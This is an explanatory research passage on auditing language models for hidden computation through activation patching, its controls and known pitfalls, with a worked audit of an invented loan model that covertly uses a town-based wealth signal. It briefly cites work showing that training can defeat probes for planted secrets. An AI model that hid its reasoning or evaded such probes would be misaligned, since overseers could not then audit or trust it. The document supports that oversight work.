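*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends swapping activations rather than removing them in most situations, and distinguishes two kinds of swap. Noising puts a component's activation from a corrupted prompt into a normal run to test whether the model needs the original. Denoising puts the normal activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

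Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a model stores a city's name twice, once in the dark subspace and once in visible directions. Noising the dark copy doesn't change the answer, because the visible copy still works, so an auditor who only used noising would miss the dark copy. Denoising it restores the answer. If a head instead needs an address in the dark subspace to find a word stored in visible directions, noising either one breaks the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

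The choice of measure also matters. If there are only two plausible answers, a swap that lowers the top answer's lead from 4 logits to 2 lowers its probability from 98% to 88%. A swap that lowers the lead from 1 to −1 has the same effect in logits but lowers the probability from 73% to 27%. The guide therefore recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure, or the way of corrupting the prompt, could change the conclusion.

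### Controls for an intervention on dark components

Two of the controls account for known functions of the dark subspace. The researcher should leave attention sinks alone, including any that form mid-text. The replacement should also have the same norm as the original dark component, so that normalisation doesn't change the model's confidence.

Choosing a fair comparison subspace is harder. Swapping a random subspace of the same dimension usually changes the activation less, because that subspace holds less of the vector. Even if the changes are matched in length, the comparison is still unfair, because models respond less to random directions than to directions along which their activations differ. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that, from layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the loss was more sensitive to a step along the difference between two real activations than to a step in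 a random direction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found the same for larger steps.

Differences between real activations can still make an unfair control. A step from the activation under test towards another one partly cancels the original activation, which adds to the effect. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) therefore uses the difference between two other activations, which changed the output less. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures how far an activation can turn in a given direction before the output changes noticeably. It compares differences between texts that do and do not express a concept with differences between randomly paired texts. The random pairs control for everything but meaning. The equivalent control for a dark swap uses a donor text that shares the property under test.

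Kuleshova and colleagues instead used a middle band that does equal damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. In Llama's last four layers, that band contained all 3,891 directions outside the dark subspace. Swapping all of them so late should replace most of the model's prediction with its prediction for another text, so the band is probably not a real match there. Kuleshova and colleagues left those layers out of their main experiments.

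The last control is to stay close to activations that the model produces on its own. Swapping real components does not guarantee this, because components from two real activations can combine into one that the model does not produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so lies outside the disc. They also found shifts away from normal activations in all three common kinds of intervention they measured.

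Such shifts are harmless if no later block responds to them, but they can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes made the network classify both B inputs as A. One of them changed class only because of a hidden unit that is zero for every normal input, so that result is no evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

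An intervention that looks harmless in one context can change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far activations moved and repeating the test in several contexts. They also found a way to train learned swaps to stay closer to normal activations, but they caution that this doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

### How a patch can make an unused direction look causal

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a trap that is specific to swapping along chosen directions. A small network shows how it works. It has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

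hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ contributes to the output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected, so no value of it can affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

If we run the network on x = 1 and copy in parts of the hidden state from a run on x = 5, a patch that captures the network's real mechanism should change the output from 1 to 5.

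| What the patch copies | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The value along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The patch along v works as well as the correct one. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, entirely because of h₁. The patch adds this difference, the vector (2, 2, 0), and so gives the dormant unit a value that no input produces. It therefore uses a difference in h₁ to change the output through the dormant unit. Copying both units in full has no effect, which is a useful warning sign.

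The team found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the answer after "Anna and Tom were cooking, and Tom passed the salt to" is "Anna". The team used an optimiser to search for a single direction that encodes which name came first.

| What they patched | Reduction in the lead of the correct name | Answers reversed |
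|---|---|---|
| Best direction inside the layer 8 feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All hidden units of that block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction inside the feed-forward block depends heavily on a part that cannot affect the output. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, the search found an even more effective direction. The patch therefore worked mainly because the block sits between two components that communicate, not because of anything the block had learned.

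### Why the residual stream is safer, but not completely safe

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because it is a bottleneck. Every update to a token's state passes through that token's vector, so no signal from an earlier component can bypass the patch at that position. Information can still bypass the patch through other tokens.

The longer version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), also looked for a part of the stream after layer 8 that every later component ignores, and found none. It could define a disconnected part only by limiting the analysis to the three attention heads that matter most for the task. The query matrices of these heads read 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions. A random vector would have half its length in those dimensions, but the paper's direction had 91%.

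This helps with the dark subspace in the middle layers, which is very unlikely to be disconnected from everything that follows. However, its directions come from W_U, so they lie at an angle to whatever a particular head reads. Swapping dark components can therefore turn variation that the head does not read into variation that it does, just as the patch along v did. Kuleshova and colleagues fixed the subspace without looking at its effect on behaviour, so their experiments carry less of this risk than an optimised search for the single most influential dark direction, which carries it in full.

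Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, and that a good description of what a network represents may include some of that variation.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test rejects even the correct direction in the small network. They keep only the part of h₃ that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patch along it. The output rises only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, because the remaining vector is shorter than one. With the vector rescaled to length one, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. They note that the original code did rescale and expect this to make the problem worse, but that expectation appears to be wrong. The misleading direction v also passes after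 rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The small network therefore can't settle whether the test works. GPT-2's feed-forward block, whose output has 768 dimensions, is a fairer case.

Their objections to the experiments are stronger. A patch that reverses only 4.2% of answers is unlikely to have captured the mechanism of a model that gets over 90% right. Percentage reductions can also exaggerate a patch's effect, because lowering an answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves its lead over the alternative without changing which answer the model gives. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which invites overfitting. But both teams find a much more effective direction in the residual stream. Whatever we call the less effective one, its effect does not show how the model normally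 solves the task.

### Is 94% of the activation space inert?

A direction that changes behaviour need not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this point about vectors that researchers add to the residual stream to change a trait such as politeness. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the logits is about Jv, where J is the Jacobian from that layer to the output. If J maps some vector n to zero, then

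J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect. If such an n exists, behaviour alone can't show which of the two the model uses. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't tell us how many such directions there are.

Venkatesh and Kurapath claim that about 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activation space is "semantically inert". If this were true, there would be little left to audit. They ran 200 prompts, computed the covariance of the activations and counted the singular values above 0.01. In one layer they found 57, out of 4,096 dimensions.

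The paper's formula, (4,096 − 57)/4,096, gives 98.6%, not the printed 94.3%. All six printed fractions equal 1 − rank/1,000, so the calculations seem to have used 1,000 instead of the actual width.

The sample size also limits the result. If each prompt contributed one vector, as the definitions imply, the covariance of the 200 vectors has rank at most 199. The formula would then give at least 95.1% for any model of this width, even one whose activations varied equally in every dimension. The measured value of 57 is below 199, so the cutoff of 0.01 and the similarity of the prompts must also affect the result.

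The biggest problem is that the method measures how much activations vary but not how that variation affects the output. A trigger present in one text in 10,000 has about a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 200 texts. If it doesn't appear, a direction that responds only to that trigger would look inert, but it could still decide the output whenever the trigger occurred. The dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' network has zero variance and the largest output weight. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their low-variance space matches the null space of J.

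The paper's other measurements suggest the opposite. It treats adding vectors perpendicular to v as an equivalent intervention because trait classifiers gave nearly the same results, but these additions moved the logits 54 to 105% as much as v did. The paper stresses that this movement was smaller than the distance between the effects of v and a random vector of the same length. In a space this large, however, v and a random vector are almost perpendicular, so the difference between them is about √2 times as long as either. From this alone we'd expect the ratio of the movement to that distance to be about 0.71, and the five ratios for Qwen are 0.67 to 0.73. The Llama ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, could mean only that v has more effect than a random vector.

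Guda found that disturbing the weakly aligned directions stops models from generating properly, which is further evidence that the space is not mostly inert. Guda also warns that output-based measures underestimate the computation in those directions, which better explains the quiet classifiers.

### An audit on an invented model

The order of the steps matters because each step limits how an auditor can interpret the next. The model in this example and all its numbers are invented. It has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and recommends whether to approve or decline loan applications. It declines applicants from Eastport more often than otherwise identical applicants from Weston, but its written reasons never mention the town. On average, the logit for "decline" minus the logit for "approve" is 1.20 higher for Eastport. The auditor wants to know whether a dark component carries this difference.

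**1. Choosing the subspace and its rank.** The auditor centres W_U, multiplies in the final RMSNorm gains and takes the 205 weakest directions. The auditor also fixes the layer (18), the comparison subspaces and two alternative ranks (64 and 410) before seeing any results, because trying many combinations and reporting the best one would be another form of search.

**2. The auditor compares its energy (squared length) with chance.** A random vector has about 5% of its energy in the dark subspace, or 22% of its length (√0.05), and 95% of random vectors of this width have between 20% and 25% of their length there. Excluding sink tokens, the model's vectors average 45% of their length, or 20% of their energy. After the auditor subtracts the average vector, this falls to 30% of their length, or 9% of their energy. Most of the excess is therefore the same for every application and can't distinguish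 the two towns.

**3. Find writers and readers in the weights.** The auditor needs to look for specific heads with a large share of their weights in the dark subspace. Finding that something reads a dark direction means little, because a model's heads together usually read the whole stream. For example, one head in layer 12 has 70% of the length of its output weights in the dark subspace, and another in layer 20 has 24% of the squared size of its value matrix there, compared with 5% by chance. The first head could use the subspace to pass information to the second.

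**4. Subtracting known functions.** The auditor estimates how much of the dark variation comes from functions researchers already understand. Position explains 20%, the identity of the current token 35% and confidence 5%, leaving 40% unexplained. The auditor also keeps the original vectors, because a town's name is itself a token and subtracting token identity might remove the signal being tested for.

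**5. Intervene with controls.** The auditor writes each application in two versions that differ only in the town. Both town names are single tokens, so the versions line up token by token. The auditor then swaps components into the Eastport version at every token except the sinks, keeping the length of each component fixed.

| Swap after layer 18 | Fall in the "decline" lead, out of 1.20 |
|---|---|
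| Dark component from the Weston version | 0.90 |
| Dark component from another Eastport applicant | 0.04 |
| 205 random directions from the Weston version | 0.06 |
| Middle band that does equal damage to ordinary text | 0.13 |
| Dark component from the Weston version, with the layer 20 head's output held at its original value | 0.12 |
| Only the part of that dark component that the layer 20 head reads | 0.81 |

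The second row shows that the swapped-in dark component has to come from a different town to produce the effect. The random swap has 5% of the 1.20 effect, as we would expect if the signal were spread evenly over all directions. The last two rows support the proposed route and make a dormant path less likely. The auditor also checks that the swapped vectors are no further from real ones than real ones are from each other, and repeats the test with three other application forms.

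**6. Decode the content.** A linear probe on the dark component identifies the town 98% of the time, only slightly better than the 96% scored by a probe on 205 random directions. The J-lens shows nothing about the town at layer 18, although words related to poverty appear after layer 20. To learn what the signal means, the auditor swaps in dark components from ten other towns. The effect closely follows each town's average income, so the component seems to carry an estimate of local wealth rather than the town's name.

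**7. Testing the method on models with a known hidden variable.** The auditor runs the same steps on ten other models. Five have learned to use a hidden variable, and five have had similar training without one. The audit flags four of the first five and one of the second. If the auditor initially thought the original model had a 10% chance of using a hidden variable, a flag would raise that to only about 31%. Ten models are also too few to measure the detection rate or the false-alarm rate well.

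Some real models could serve as test cases. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses patching and probes to trace a known trigger through Gaperon, a Llama-style model with the same width and number of layers as the invented one. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) studied five models that carry a planted secret. They found that probes can detect the secret, that training can defeat the probes, and that a narrower test set restores detection.

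**8. Report what remains unexplained.** The dark component accounts for 0.90 of the 1.20 gap, so other directions probably carry the remaining 0.30. The layer 20 head leaves 0.12 of the dark component's effect unexplained. These results would show hidden computation, since the model uses local wealth without mentioning it, but they would not show that training favored hiding the signal.

The report should also include the 40% of dark variation that the auditor could not explain. The wealth signal makes up only 1% of the total, so the unexplained part could contain dozens of signals of that size. The audit tested one decision at one layer and would have missed any signals that affect something else.
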